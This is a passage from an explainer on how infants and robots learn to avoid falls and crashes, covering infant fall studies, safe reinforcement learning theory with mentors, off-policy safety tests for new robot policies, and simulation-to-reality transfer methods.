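Medical Xpress (2012) describes further evidence for her view. Experienced walkers who refused to walk over a drop often found another way down, which someone afraid of the edge would be less likely to do. In the experiment by Karasik and colleagues, the 18-month-olds sat down and scooted, or backed down feet first, on almost half of the trials, though none of their mothers had suggested it.

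If Burnay and colleagues are right that caution carries over from crawling to walking, Adolph's argument from posture becomes weaker. The argument from other ways down still holds, and their results support it, since 12 of the 28 walkers who avoided falling from the dry drop climbed down safely. These infants may still have felt some fear, because a person can climb down a ladder competently with a racing heart. The drop-off tests record what an infant chooses to do at a height, so they could miss a reaction that shows up in heart rate.

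A robot that knew what its body can do could carry a small basket of laundry downstairs but refuse one that is too heavy. It could not make this distinction from a general aversion to drops alone. Whether infants' caution reflects knowledge of what their bodies can do or a general aversion to drops, they can develop it largely without learning it from falls.

### How often infants fall and how badly

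Danyang Han and Adolph filmed 138 infants aged 13 to 19 months during free play in a laboratory playroom and examined 563 falls. The infants fussed after only 4% of the falls, and their caregivers showed concern after 8%. Infants were usually playing again within seconds. They moved around as much as before and did not avoid the objects or raised places involved in their falls.

*Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains why these falls do so little harm. Infants are short, light and slow, so a fall involves about one eighteenth of the energy it would at an adult's size and speed. They also bend their knees, put out their hands and usually land on well-padded body parts. Most of their falls cause no harm, so they count as real experience but not as real failure. A robot as tall and heavy as an adult would lack this protection.

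Infants in free play fall about 17 times an hour. The setting does not seem to explain this rate, because an earlier comparison cited in *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?* (Marencakova, Price and colleagues, 2019) found similar rates at home and in a laboratory playroom. The 2019 paper's own study of home videos found that new walkers fell more often than walkers with better control, although many of the clips lasted less than 20 seconds.

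Falls look much more dangerous in hospital records. *Mechanisms and Severity of Injuries in Infants and Children <2 Years* (Groß, Schauß and colleagues, 2026) covers the records of 29,574 children under two at a Vienna trauma centre. Falls caused 78% of the injuries, including 10 of the 13 cases of bleeding inside the skull. They were also the leading cause of injuries that needed surgery, accounting for 85 of the 228 operations.

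These findings are compatible because children are taken to a trauma centre only when someone thinks they need treatment. An infant who plays actively for three hours a day and falls 17 times an hour would fall about 9,000 times in six months. In Han and Adolph's study, only 2% of infants had ever had a fall that needed medical attention. If each of those infants had one such fall, about one fall in 450,000 would need medical attention. Even if the true rate were several times higher, serious falls would still be extremely rare.

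In the Vienna data, falls also account for many of the serious injuries mainly because there are so many falls. About 0.4% of the children who came in after a fall needed an operation, compared with about 2% of those with other injuries. The falls that bring children to hospital also often differ from those possible in a playroom with low furniture. Some of the worst injuries in Vienna followed falls from the first to the fourth floor of a building.

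Surveys of parents include injuries that never reach a hospital. *Unintentional injuries and potential determinants of falls in young children*, an Italian study, followed children from birth. About a quarter had at least one injury in their first year, and falls from raised surfaces caused 77% of these injuries. *Anthropo-Mechanical Cradles* cites a British-led survey in which parents recalled 3,357 falls by babies up to six months old. Of these falls, 14% caused a visible injury, and fewer than 1% caused concussion or a broken bone. Parents are likely to forget minor falls, so these percentages may be too high.

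An infant therefore gets a lot of practice from harmless falls and almost none from serious ones. A single fall from a high window could be fatal, so adults lock the windows rather than let infants learn by falling.

### A simulated robot on infants' paths

Harmless falls might still help infants learn to walk, and a stronger penalty for each fall might help them learn faster. Researchers cannot test this by making falls hurt more for some infants than for others, so Ossmy and colleagues used a simulated robot loosely based on Nao, a humanoid 57 cm tall.

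The researchers recorded the walking paths of 75 infants aged 15 months during free play. They sorted the infants into five groups of 15 by how varied their paths were, then joined four minutes of walking from each infant into a one-hour training path for each group. The robot had to follow the curves, turns and stops of these paths across a simulated field.

The robot could already walk very slowly. During training, it adjusted 24 numbers that controlled its gait, such as its step length, its step duration and how high it lifted its feet. It earned reward for moving towards each destination, earned more for arriving sooner than the infant had, and lost reward for overshooting a stop. The researchers also subtracted 0, 2.5, 5, 10 or 500 points for each fall. The standard penalty in earlier work was 5.

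They tested each trained robot for an hour, either on the path it had practised or on one of the other four. They ran 12,500 simulations, 100 for each combination of five training paths, five penalties and five test paths.

Robots trained with no fall penalty walked farthest and improved most, even though the score used to measure improvement subtracted the standard 5 points for each fall during the test. Those trained with a penalty of 500 did worst. This held on both practised and new paths, and lower penalties generally helped more on the new ones.

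A large penalty for falling may stop the robot from trying movements that could become useful. Suppose a faster gait earns 20 extra points but causes one fall. With a penalty of 5, the robot still gains 15 points and can keep improving that gait. With a penalty of 500, it loses 480 points and will probably return to a slower gait.

The advantage was consistent but small. Ossmy and colleagues' test statistics imply that the penalty explains only about 1% of the variation in how far robots walked on practised paths. Even with zero penalty, a robot that fell lost time and therefore reward. The experiment shows that this robot needed no extra punishment for falling, but not that it could have learned as well if falling had not reduced its reward at all.

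It also tested only walking. The field had no stairs or cliffs, and the robot did not choose where to go. A penalty that discourages useful steps on level ground might still help at the top of a staircase, where one wrong step could destroy the robot.

Infants also seem to treat these two kinds of learning differently. Most of their everyday falls happen because their legs give way, they lose their balance or they trip over their own feet. Avoiding the places where they fell would not prevent such falls, and it would leave them with fewer and fewer places to walk.

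But infants can learn to avoid a place by falling there if the place clearly caused the fall. Ossmy and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants repeatedly fell into a soft foam pit with distinctive markings. Through these harmless falls, the infants began to touch the pit more before crossing, hesitate for longer, and avoid it or find another way across. A padded practice area with a clearly marked hazard could teach a robot in the same way, as long as the robot can later recognise the hazard without the markings.

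## Mathematical results on learning danger without failing

The cliff gridworld, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, shows how the number of failures a learner needs depends on what it knows beforehand. A robot moves one square at a time on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for a step off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start.

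The robot can stand on 37 squares before it reaches the goal, and on each it can try to move up, down, left or right. This gives 148 pairs of a state (here, the robot's square) and an action. Eleven pairs lead off the cliff: moving right from the start, and moving down from each of the ten squares just above the cliff.

The simplest learner keeps a table with a separate value for each pair of square and action, and it changes a value only after taking that action on that square. A fall from the fifth column does not change the value for the sixth, so the learner has to fall 11 times to learn that all 11 moves are bad. It may find a good route after fewer falls, but it has learned nothing about the moves it has not tried.

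A learner that has the transition rules, which specify where each move leads, does not need to fall. It can look up the 11 moves that lead onto the cliff and rule them out before taking a step, much as LeCun's driver can predict what will happen at the edge of the road. To do this, it must also know that landing on a cliff square is bad, which the transition rules do not include.

A learner that generalises between states needs few falls or none. If it describes each move by the kind of square the move leads to, one fall is enough to rule out all 11 moves off the cliff, and it needs no falls if it has already learned about cliffs elsewhere. But the description has to be right. Suppose the learner concludes from one fall that moving down from the second-lowest row is always bad. This is true for ten of the row's twelve squares, but moving down from the last square is the only way to reach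 the goal, so the robot never arrives.

### Agents that must try everything

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that a learner can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. In the gridworld, for example, a fall only returns the robot to the start. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied what happens without this assumption.

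Cohen and his co-authors considered agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that over time an agent's expected future reward approaches the best that any policy could achieve from its current position. The agent must do this in every computable environment, which is any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. They also assumed that the real environment offers no way to collect nearly maximal reward forever.

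They proved that, under these conditions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to cause. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation. For example, a robot that can no longer move its legs cannot walk off a roof.

The proof compares two worlds. In the first, a robot steps off a ledge nine times, survives, and never does it again. The second is identical except that a tenth step off the ledge would bring maximal reward forever. The robot has the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. It therefore never gets that reward in the second world and is not asymptotically optimal there. To be asymptotically optimal in every world, the robot has to take the tenth step and, by the same argument,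 every step after it. If each step has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 500 of them is below 1%.

Requiring an agent to be asymptotically optimal is enough to ruin it, even though the requirement is weak. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current situation, so an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if no policy could get it out.

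The result depends on the agent being unable to rule out any computable world in advance. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, although it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity. A robot that starts with knowledge of gravity can likewise rule out a world that rewards the tenth fall. It loses the guarantee of doing well in that world, but engineers don't need that guarantee.

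An agent can also stop exploring once it expects another attempt to lower its reward. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives half a point. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and a full point from then on, but the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it will never give anything. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected average reward, in which later rewards count for less, from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still receives nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt would then give an expected average of at most 0.46, so an agent that maximises its expected reward stops trying.

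This agent may miss something good, but it does not have to keep testing ledges. The theorem therefore shows only that a robot cannot both stay safe and be guaranteed to eventually find the best behaviour in every conceivable world. It does not show that every robot must fail in order to learn about danger.

### Learning from a limited number of harms

Learning which actions are safe is easier than learning which action is best. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives the learner a damage signal that is 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version of the method, the learner picks at random among the actions it has not ruled out, and permanently rules out any action that causes harm. Each unsafe action then causes exactly one harm, and the learner never rules out a safe action. An action that causes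 harm with probability *p* is ruled out after 1/*p* attempts on average.

With many states, the learner also rules out actions that can lead to a state where every action is unsafe. In the cliff gridworld, it would fall exactly 11 times. If it could try any remaining pair of square and action at any time, it would need about 425 attempts on average to find all 11 bad moves, after which it would never fall again. A learner that keeps taking 10% of its actions at random will still fall occasionally, even after it has learned which moves are bad.

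Castellano and colleagues proved that the expected number of attempts is finite for any problem with a finite number of states and actions. Their bound grows with the number of state-action pairs, the delay between an unsafe action and the harm it causes, and the rarity of the least likely events. They accept that some harm will occur, because a learner without a model cannot avoid unsafe events during training.

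Whether this is good enough depends on the harm. A household might accept 11 dropped plastic cups, but not 11 falls onto a child. A finite number of failures can also be very large. In the researchers' demonstration, a simulated robot moved around a small square room with an obstacle in the middle. The researchers divided its positions, headings and steering commands into 28,224 combinations and ran two million episodes to learn which were unsafe.

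The robot then learned to reach a target using only the actions it had not ruled out, and succeeded in all 100 test runs. An ordinary learner succeeded in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 training episodes, and again in 49 after 50,000. But this comparison excludes the two million episodes in which the first robot learned to avoid collisions.

A robot with cameras has far too many states for a table. Engineers can instead use a neural network, such as a learned safety critic that estimates how dangerous an action is, but the proof does not cover such a network. The proof for many states also assumes that the learner can try any action in any state, whereas a real robot must first reach a state, such as being halfway down an icy slope, before it can try an action there.

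The learner also can't tell when it has found every danger. If an action causes harm once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is still a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts will all go well. If the learner knew the lowest probability of harm that a dangerous action could have, it could work out how many harmless attempts are enough to treat an action as safe.

A learner may have to cause harm more times when some harm is acceptable than when none is. Suppose engineers accept actions that cause harm up to 10% of the time. One harm no longer proves that an action is unsafe, so the learner has to estimate how often the action causes harm. Castellano and colleagues do this with a statistical test that runs until the evidence against an action is strong enough. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 5% rate, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting an action at the lower rate, takes roughly 150 attempts. If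 the action's true rate is 10%, about 15 of those attempts will cause harm.

### Asking a mentor

A learner can avoid these harms if someone who already knows the dangers shows it what to do. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor, handing over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They proved that the chance of Mentee handing over control approaches zero over time, and that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

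Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which took away 30 points at every later step, and a 20% chance of containing a dispenser that usually gave 1 point. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee scored higher on average than the mentor and higher than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

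Mentee could learn without failing because its mentor supplied the knowledge of the traps. It still has no guarantee of safety when it acts on its own, since it may wrongly predict that an unfamiliar action is safe.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often a learner has to ask a mentor for help. In each round, the robot meets a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The robot tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through all the rounds.

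The *regret* is the mentor's chance of getting through all the rounds minus the robot's. In most research on learning from a sequence of decisions, it is enough for the average regret per round to approach zero, but this allows an unlimited number of serious mistakes. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach zero.

They also assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If two situations are a distance *d* apart, using the mentor's action for one situation in the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* × *d*, where *L* is a fixed number. The robot does not need to know *L*. It also never observes how close it came to a catastrophe, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

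Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with this assumption, a robot whose rate of asking approaches zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, including when the mentor could avoid one with certainty. But if the mentor follows a rule from a known and sufficiently simple set, both the total regret and the rate of asking can approach zero.

Suppose a mentor lets a robot carry a laundry basket downstairs only if the basket weighs less than some limit, which the robot does not know. Once the mentor has approved 8 kg and refused 12 kg, the robot has to ask only about weights in between. Each answer narrows that range, so the robot can learn the limit without dropping a basket. If the baskets are equally likely to weigh anything from 0 to 20 kg and the limit is 10 kg, the robot will ask roughly 14 times over the first 1,000 baskets and only once or twice over the next 1,000.

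This works because the robot knows the mentor's rule is a weight limit, and because the weights are spread out. Someone who chose every basket from the undecided range could make the robot ask every time. Plaut and colleagues deal with this by requiring either that the situations are not too concentrated, or that the set of possible rules is simple enough to learn even when an opponent chooses the situations.

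Their definition of regret compares the robot and the mentor in the same sequence of situations, so it does not penalize the robot for getting into a bad situation, such as walking onto a narrow ledge where even the mentor would probably fall. A 2025 extension of this work covers irreversible dynamics, in which an action can permanently change the situations that follow.

A mentor may also fail to recognise some dangers. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar. Such a person could demonstrate safe behaviour but might not step in when a robot started doing something strange.

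### Testing a new policy before using it

Suppose a robot already works safely, and engineers have trained a faster policy for it in simulation. Trying the new policy on the robot could cause the harm they want to rule out. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents a method called Dejavu that tests the new policy using only real runs of the old one.

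The robot receives a reward and a cost at each step. The cost lies between zero and a known maximum, and can measure harm or how close the robot came to it. *J*(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and *J*<sub>C</sub>(π) is its expected total cost, with later steps counting for less in both. The engineers set a limit ℓ on the cost and want to solve this problem:

maximise *J*(π) subject to *J*<sub>C</sub>(π) ≤ ℓ

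A policy counts as safe if it respects the limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a safe policy may still cause harm in some runs.

The engineers train a candidate policy in simulation and then stop changing it. The robot keeps working under the old policy and records what it does. For each recorded action, the method divides the probability that the candidate would choose it by the probability that the old policy would. If the ratio is 2, the candidate would take that action twice as often in the same situation, so the resulting penalty should count double.

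In a run with several steps, the method multiplies the ratios of all actions up to the step where a cost occurs. Statisticians call this *importance weighting*. The physics of the floor and the glass affects both policies in the same way, so it cancels out of the ratio. The method can therefore estimate the candidate's cost in the real world without a model of that world.

### An example with two actions

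Suppose a robot carries a glass of water and chooses once per trip whether to walk slowly or fast. The penalty is 1 if the water rises to within a centimetre of the rim, which is a harmless warning, and 0 otherwise. The old policy walks fast on 20% of trips, and the candidate policy would walk fast on 50%. In 1,000 trips under the old policy, the robot records 16 warnings.

| Pace | Old policy | Candidate | Weight | Trips | Warnings | Weighted warnings |
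|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 800 | 8 | 5 |
| Fast | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 200 | 8 | 20 |

The weighted warnings add up to 25, so the candidate should cause about 25 warnings per 1,000 trips. A direct calculation gives the same answer. The warning rates are 1% for slow trips and 4% for fast ones, which average 2.5%.

The engineers have set a limit of 50 warnings per 1,000 trips, but the 1,000 recorded trips may have been lucky. The method therefore calculates an upper bound on the candidate's cost by means of an imaginary bet. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. Each trip multiplies the money by

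1 + λ(*m* − *Y*)

Here *Y* is the weighted cost of the trip and *m* is the limit, both divided by the largest weighted cost possible in one trip. λ is the size of the bet. In this example the largest weighted cost is 2.5, so *m* is 0.05/2.5, or 0.02. With λ at 0.5, a trip without a warning multiplies the money by 1.01. A warning on a slow trip multiplies it by 0.885, and a warning on a fast trip by 0.51.

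After the 1,000 trips, the bettor has about 31 units. If the candidate's real cost were at or above the limit, the money would not grow on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units would be at most 1 in 20. Engineers who accept a 5% chance of error can therefore use the candidate once the money reaches 20 units, which takes about 870 trips on average.

Tangri and Calliess write the general test as *U*<sub>n</sub> + *c*<sub>>H</sub> ≤ ℓ, where *U*<sub>n</sub> is the upper bound after *n* runs and *c*<sub>>H</sub> is the most cost that could still arise after the recording of a run stops. The second term is zero for the glass, since each trip has only one decision. Their method also adjusts the size of the bet as data arrive. The bound holds for every number of runs at once, so engineers can check it after each batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes. With an ordinary bound for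 a fixed number of runs, repeated checking would raise the chance of approving an unsafe policy.

Robots receive many updates, and the chances of error add up. The method therefore sets a total error budget for the robot's lifetime and releases it in shrinking portions of one half, one sixth, one twelfth and so on. These portions never add up to more than 1, however many updates there are. When a candidate passes, its share of the budget carries over to the next test. In the published experiments, the chance that the robot would ever use a policy over the limit was at most 10%, including a 2.5% allowance for an unsafe starting policy.

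### Why a poor simulator costs data and not safety

The simulator produces the candidate but plays no part in the test. Because of the sim-to-real gap, the candidate may break the limit on a real floor. If so, the weighted costs will tend to reflect this, because they come from the old policy's runs on the real floor, and the candidate will probably fail the test. The guarantee holds however bad the simulator is, as long as the engineers do not use the test data to train or choose the candidate.

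A poor simulator can still waste a lot of data. Suppose the limit for the glass had been 30 warnings per 1,000 trips, only slightly above the candidate's 25. The test would then need about 14,000 trips on average, even with a well-chosen bet. A simulator that underestimates how often warnings occur tends to produce candidates this close to the limit, or at or over it. The robot then needs far more data to approve a candidate, or collects data on one that never passes.

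Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three tasks: a simulated runner with a speed limit, a vehicle that had to reach a goal without entering hazard zones, and a 4-by-4 frozen lake with icy squares. They deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic. On the lake, for example, moves succeeded 50% of the time in training but only 30% to 40% of the time in the environment that stood in for reality.

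The method stayed within its permitted error rate in all three tasks. It earned more reward than the other two safe methods, one of which trains against disagreement between simulators. A fourth method, which learned directly in the stand-in for reality, earned the most but often used policies that broke the limit.

The stand-ins for reality were also simulators, so the results do not show how well the method works with worn joints or faulty sensors. The method also needed a lot of data. The runner used about 9.6 million steps on average, out of a limit of 10 million. A real robot making 50 decisions a second would take about 53 hours to collect that many, plus the time to reset it after each of about 9,600 runs.

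Long runs can also produce very large weights. If the candidate is just 1% more likely than the old policy to choose each of 1,000 recorded actions, that run's weight exceeds 20,000, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore penalise candidates in training for differing from the old policy, and cap the weights at about 2.7. But the cap can only lower the estimated cost, so it can make a candidate look safer than it is.

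The proof assumes that the weights never exceed the cap, but in the tests they sometimes did, so the guarantee does not strictly cover these runs. On average, the capped weights kept 98% of their proper total on the lake, 92% for the vehicle and 80% for the runner. If 20% were missing at every step of the runner's task, the method could in the worst case underestimate the cost by about 20 units, when the limit was 5. The real error was probably much smaller, because separate evaluations found the method within its permitted error rate.

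### Actions the old policy never takes

The test works only if the old policy sometimes does what the candidate would do more often. If the old policy walked fast on only 1% of trips, each warning on a fast trip would have a weight of 50, and the test would need about 17,000 trips on average instead of 870. If the old policy never walked fast, the weight would require dividing by zero. The records would contain no evidence about fast trips, so no amount of data from that policy could show that the candidate is safe.

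The robot can extend its range gradually. After approving a policy that walks fast on half of its trips, engineers can use data from its runs to test one that walks fast on 80%. But they can't use this method to approve a robot's first step onto a staircase, however many safe runs it has on level floors. They have to get the missing evidence another way, for example by holding the robot in a harness while it tries the stairs.

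### Whether real robots meet the assumptions

Each way of learning without failure requires something else, which a real robot usually has only in part. The clearest example is the transition rules that let the gridworld learner avoid failure. Engineers know how things fall, but they rarely know how slippery a particular kitchen floor is or how much force an old glass can take, so they still need real data on both.

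Many robots could have a mentor, since a person can operate them remotely or stand nearby. Asking the mentor works for decisions that can wait, such as whether to carry a heavy basket downstairs. A robot that has begun to tip over may have less than a second to react, which is too little time to ask, so it has to rely on earlier training to keep its balance.

Advice and experience also carry over only between situations that are similar in the ways that affect danger. A closed glass door looks much like an open doorway to a camera, but only the doorway is safe to walk through. Plaut and colleagues require only that some description of the situation makes dangerous differences large, and their robot need not know which one. But the description can't reflect a difference that no sensor detects. A change to the body can also keep experience from carrying over, as with the infants who avoided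 a drop when crawling but stepped off it when walking.

A safe starting policy is probably the easiest to find, because many robots in service already move slowly and keep away from people. Engineers still have to establish that it is safe, which takes real runs that could go wrong. They also need the robot's surroundings to stay the same. Tangri and Calliess assume independent runs from a fixed range of starting conditions and unchanging physics. A household robot, however, works without resets while its joints wear and people move the furniture.

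Rare and serious harms are the hardest to handle this way. Suppose the weights never exceed 2.5, as with the glass, and engineers want to show that a new policy injures somebody in fewer than one run in a million. Even if no injuries occurred, the betting test would need about 15 million runs with the same bet size. For such harms, engineers need evidence that does not depend on counting runs, such as evidence that the motor is too weak to injure anyone.

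## Training on simulated falls and crashes

A robot can learn to keep its balance or avoid walls from falls and crashes that happen only in a simulator. Whether the learned policy works on the physical robot depends on how closely the simulator matches that robot and how well training prepared the policy for the differences.

### How simulated falls teach balance

To teach a four-legged robot to walk, engineers can use a modern simulator to run thousands of copies of the robot at once on a graphics processor, all under the same policy. At first, most copies topple within a second or two. When a copy falls, the simulator ends that attempt and stands it up again. The training procedure updates the policy after every short batch of steps.

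Ending an attempt when the simulated robot falls already penalises the fall. If the robot earns 1 point for each second of walking and an attempt lasts up to 20 seconds, falling after 3 seconds loses it the 17 points it could still have earned. Designers may not need to subtract further points for the fall, as with the simulated robot that Ossmy and colleagues trained on infants' paths.

*UniBYD* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained robot hands with 4,096 simulated copies. If that many simulated walking robots each fell once every two seconds, they would fall 9,000 times in less than five seconds of simulated time. An active infant takes about six months to fall that often. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) could run 200 million training steps in under an hour on one graphics card. A physical robot that makes 50 decisions a second would need about 46 days without a break to complete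 as many steps.

More simulated failures do not always help. Tian and colleagues set out to teach robot hands from recordings of people handling objects. Their simulator ended an attempt as soon as the object strayed too far from its recorded path, so an untrained policy failed almost at once and rarely practised the later steps. The researchers therefore had the simulator start by carrying out the recorded action instead of the policy's own, and they added an invisible force that held the object near its path. They gradually reduced both aids to zero over the first 150 rounds of training. Adding these aids to a basic version of the method raised the success rate in simulation by 31 percentage points on average.

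If the simulation stops when the robot falls, the robot also learns nothing about landing. To reduce the damage from unavoidable falls, engineers can continue the simulation through the impact and subtract reward for hard blows to the head or joints. The simulator must then model the forces of the impact accurately, whereas training a robot only to stay upright requires accurate physics just up to the point where a fall becomes unavoidable. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) names physical contact as a key source of error in simulators.

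### Practice in many different simulators

A policy trained in only one simulator may come to depend on that simulator's flaws. For example, if simulated feet never slip, the policy may learn to push off at an angle that would throw a real robot onto its side. Domain randomization discourages this by giving each simulated copy of the robot its own friction, weight, motor strength, delay and sensor noise, so a movement earns reward reliably only if it works across the whole range.

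The idea of training on simulated crashes goes back to *CAD2RL* (Sadeghi and Levine, 2016), which trained a drone policy to avoid indoor collisions without any real images. Sergey Levine now argues that information about the world has to come from the world. The network predicts the probability of a collision from one camera image and a possible movement. It learned from simulated flights through 3D models of indoor spaces. Sadeghi and Levine varied how these spaces looked so that they did not need a realistic simulator, and then flew a real quadrotor indoors.

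All of the drone's training crashes were simulated, but another team later crashed a real drone on purpose to teach it. Josh Tobin and colleagues called the general method domain randomization, as it is still known, in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017). *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018) credits the drone with inspiring the method.

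Walls are an easy hazard to simulate because a designer can draw them and a camera can usually see them. Walking depends more on things the robot can't see, such as how slippery the floor is. A policy that has to suit every possible floor at once may shuffle slowly across all of them. It can do better if it identifies which kind of floor it is on.

A robot's recent movements provide evidence about physical conditions such as friction. If a foot slid further than the motor commands should have moved it, the floor is probably slippery. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method called rapid motor adaptation, which uses such evidence. In simulation, where the true friction and weight are available, one network learns to summarise them, and the policy learns to act on the summary. On the real robot, another network estimates the summary from recent sensor readings and commands.

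In 2020 Joonho Lee and colleagues used a related method for ANYmal, a four-legged robot developed at ETH Zurich. They trained a teacher policy that could access the simulator's hidden values, then trained a student policy to imitate it using only what the robot can sense. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, researchers have since used teacher and student policies to train a humanoid to walk, and policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing.

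A robot that adapts from its recent movements has to touch ice before it can estimate how slippery the ice is. This may be soon enough on a level floor, where the robot can recover from one bad step, but not at the top of a staircase.

### A delay outside the trained range

Suppose engineers train a walking robot in simulation with motor delays of 0 to 20 milliseconds, but the real robot's motors take 35 milliseconds to respond. If somebody pushes the robot and it starts to tip at 60 degrees a second, it tips by 2.1 degrees before its motors react. At that speed in simulation, it never tipped by more than 1.2 degrees before they reacted. The real robot's correction starts and ends late, so the robot swings too far the other way. Each further correction can make the swing larger until the robot falls.

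The adaptation network may not solve this, because it was never trained on a delay above 20 milliseconds. It might estimate the delay as 20 milliseconds, or estimate that the motor is weak when the response is only late. The policy might still work, but its training provides no evidence that it will. Running millions more simulations in the same range would not reveal the problem, because the policy can handle every delay in that range.

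Engineers can measure a real robot's response delay without a fall or crash. They can hang the robot from a stand, command a small movement of one joint and time the response. They can then train the robot in simulation with delays of up to 50 milliseconds.

### What simulators get wrong

Engineers can correct a range only if they know it needs correcting. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that the sim-to-real gap consists of many smaller gaps. The table shows some of the simplifications they list, with examples of their possible effects.

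| What the simulator represents | Common simplification | What could happen on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Rigid parts and perfect joints | The frame bends and the joints have play, so a foot lands off target |
| Contact | A few contact points and simple friction | A foot or fingertip slips where the simulated one held |
| Motors | An immediate response in proportion to the command | Corrections arrive late, and the robot shakes or overshoots |
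| Battery | Constant voltage | The voltage drops under load, and a leg is too weak for a quick recovery step |
| Depth camera | Simple random noise | Readings go missing at the edges of objects, including the edge of a step |
| Communication | No delays or lost messages | The robot freezes or moves in jerks |
| People | Fixed patterns of movement | The robot counts on somebody stepping aside, and the person stays put |

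Some of these errors are hard to remove even with good measurements. Gears wear and motors change with temperature, so a value that was right last month may be wrong today. Many motors also have firmware with filters and limits that the manufacturer does not let users inspect.

Safety measures can also widen the gap between simulation and reality. Engineers often set up virtual walls that keep a real robot inside its work area but omit them from the simulator, so the policy is never trained on the sudden stops they cause. The simulation should therefore include the real robot's safety measures.

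A policy can transfer to a real robot even if the simulator is imperfect. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the difference between simulation and reality from the difference in how well the policy performs in each. If a policy has the robot step over a cable with a wide margin, a one-centimetre error in the simulated leg will not make the robot trip.

Performance can still differ greatly between simulation and reality. Tian and colleagues report that their policies succeeded more than 95% of the time in simulation on the tasks they later tried with real robot hands. The real hands succeeded in 26 of 50 trials with two fingers, 32 of 50 with three and 35 of 50 with five, or 62% overall. The failure rate rose from less than 5% to 38%, although Tian and colleagues call the drop in success slight.

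In 19% of the 150 trials, the hand bumped into the object and moved it or knocked it over before gripping it. It dropped the object in 9%, reached a joint or workspace limit in 7%, and hit the table in 3%. Inaccurate physics in the simulation may not explain all of these failures, because the real system also had to find the object with a camera and move an arm into position, which added errors.

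Across the full set of simulated tasks, the average success rate ranged from 58% to 86%, depending on the type of hand and whether the task needed two of them. The tasks tried on real hands had a 95% success rate in simulation, so they must have been easier than average there. The fall to 62% on real hands therefore measures the gap between simulation and reality for a favourable selection of tasks. It also shows that a high simulated score can be a poor guide to how often a real robot will drop things.

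### Adding a cost where simulators disagree

SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues, uses the differences between randomized simulators as a warning. As in the glass example, it sets a limit on expected total cost. Ordinary domain randomization applies this limit to the average cost across simulators. Training pushes the policy to earn as much reward as the limit allows, which often leaves no margin. If the limit is 2 falls in 100 runs and the simulators slightly underestimate the risk, a policy that reaches the limit in simulation will exceed it in reality. As and colleagues prove with a small example that this can happen however close the simulators are to the real world.

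They also derive a bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γ*L*/(1 − γ) × average gap

The gap is the distance between the simulated and the real result of an action. *L* measures how sharply future costs change with a small change in the robot's state, and γ is the factor that reduces the weight of costs with each later step. If γ is 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even a small error at every step can have a large effect.

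Nobody can calculate the gap without real data. SPiDR therefore takes the robot's current state *s* and its action *a*, asks *n* differently randomized simulators for the next state, and measures how much the answers vary. During training, it replaces the ordinary cost *c* with

*c*(*s*, *a*) + λ*v*(*s*, *a*)

where *v*(*s*, *a*) is the variance of the predictions, added up over all the measurements that describe the robot, and λ sets how much this variance counts.

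Suppose four simulators predict how far a robot will lean after its next step. On a dry floor they predict 2, 2, 3 and 3 degrees, a variance of 0.25. On a wet floor they predict 2, 4, 8 and 10 degrees, a variance of 10. Multiplying each variance by a λ of 0.05 adds a penalty of 0.0125 to the dry step and 0.5 to the wet step. If the penalty for a fall is 1, the wet step's added penalty is half that of a fall, even though the robot fell in none of the four simulators.

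The variance tends to be high where balance is fragile. In a simulated task where a cart balances a pole, it was highest when the pole was almost upright and a small push could send it either way. As and colleagues also compared SPiDR with simply tightening the limit during training. On a real model car, tightening the limit failed even when it was set to zero, because the training procedure could not find a policy that met it. A tighter limit also requires the same extra caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

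#### Tests on a car and a walking robot

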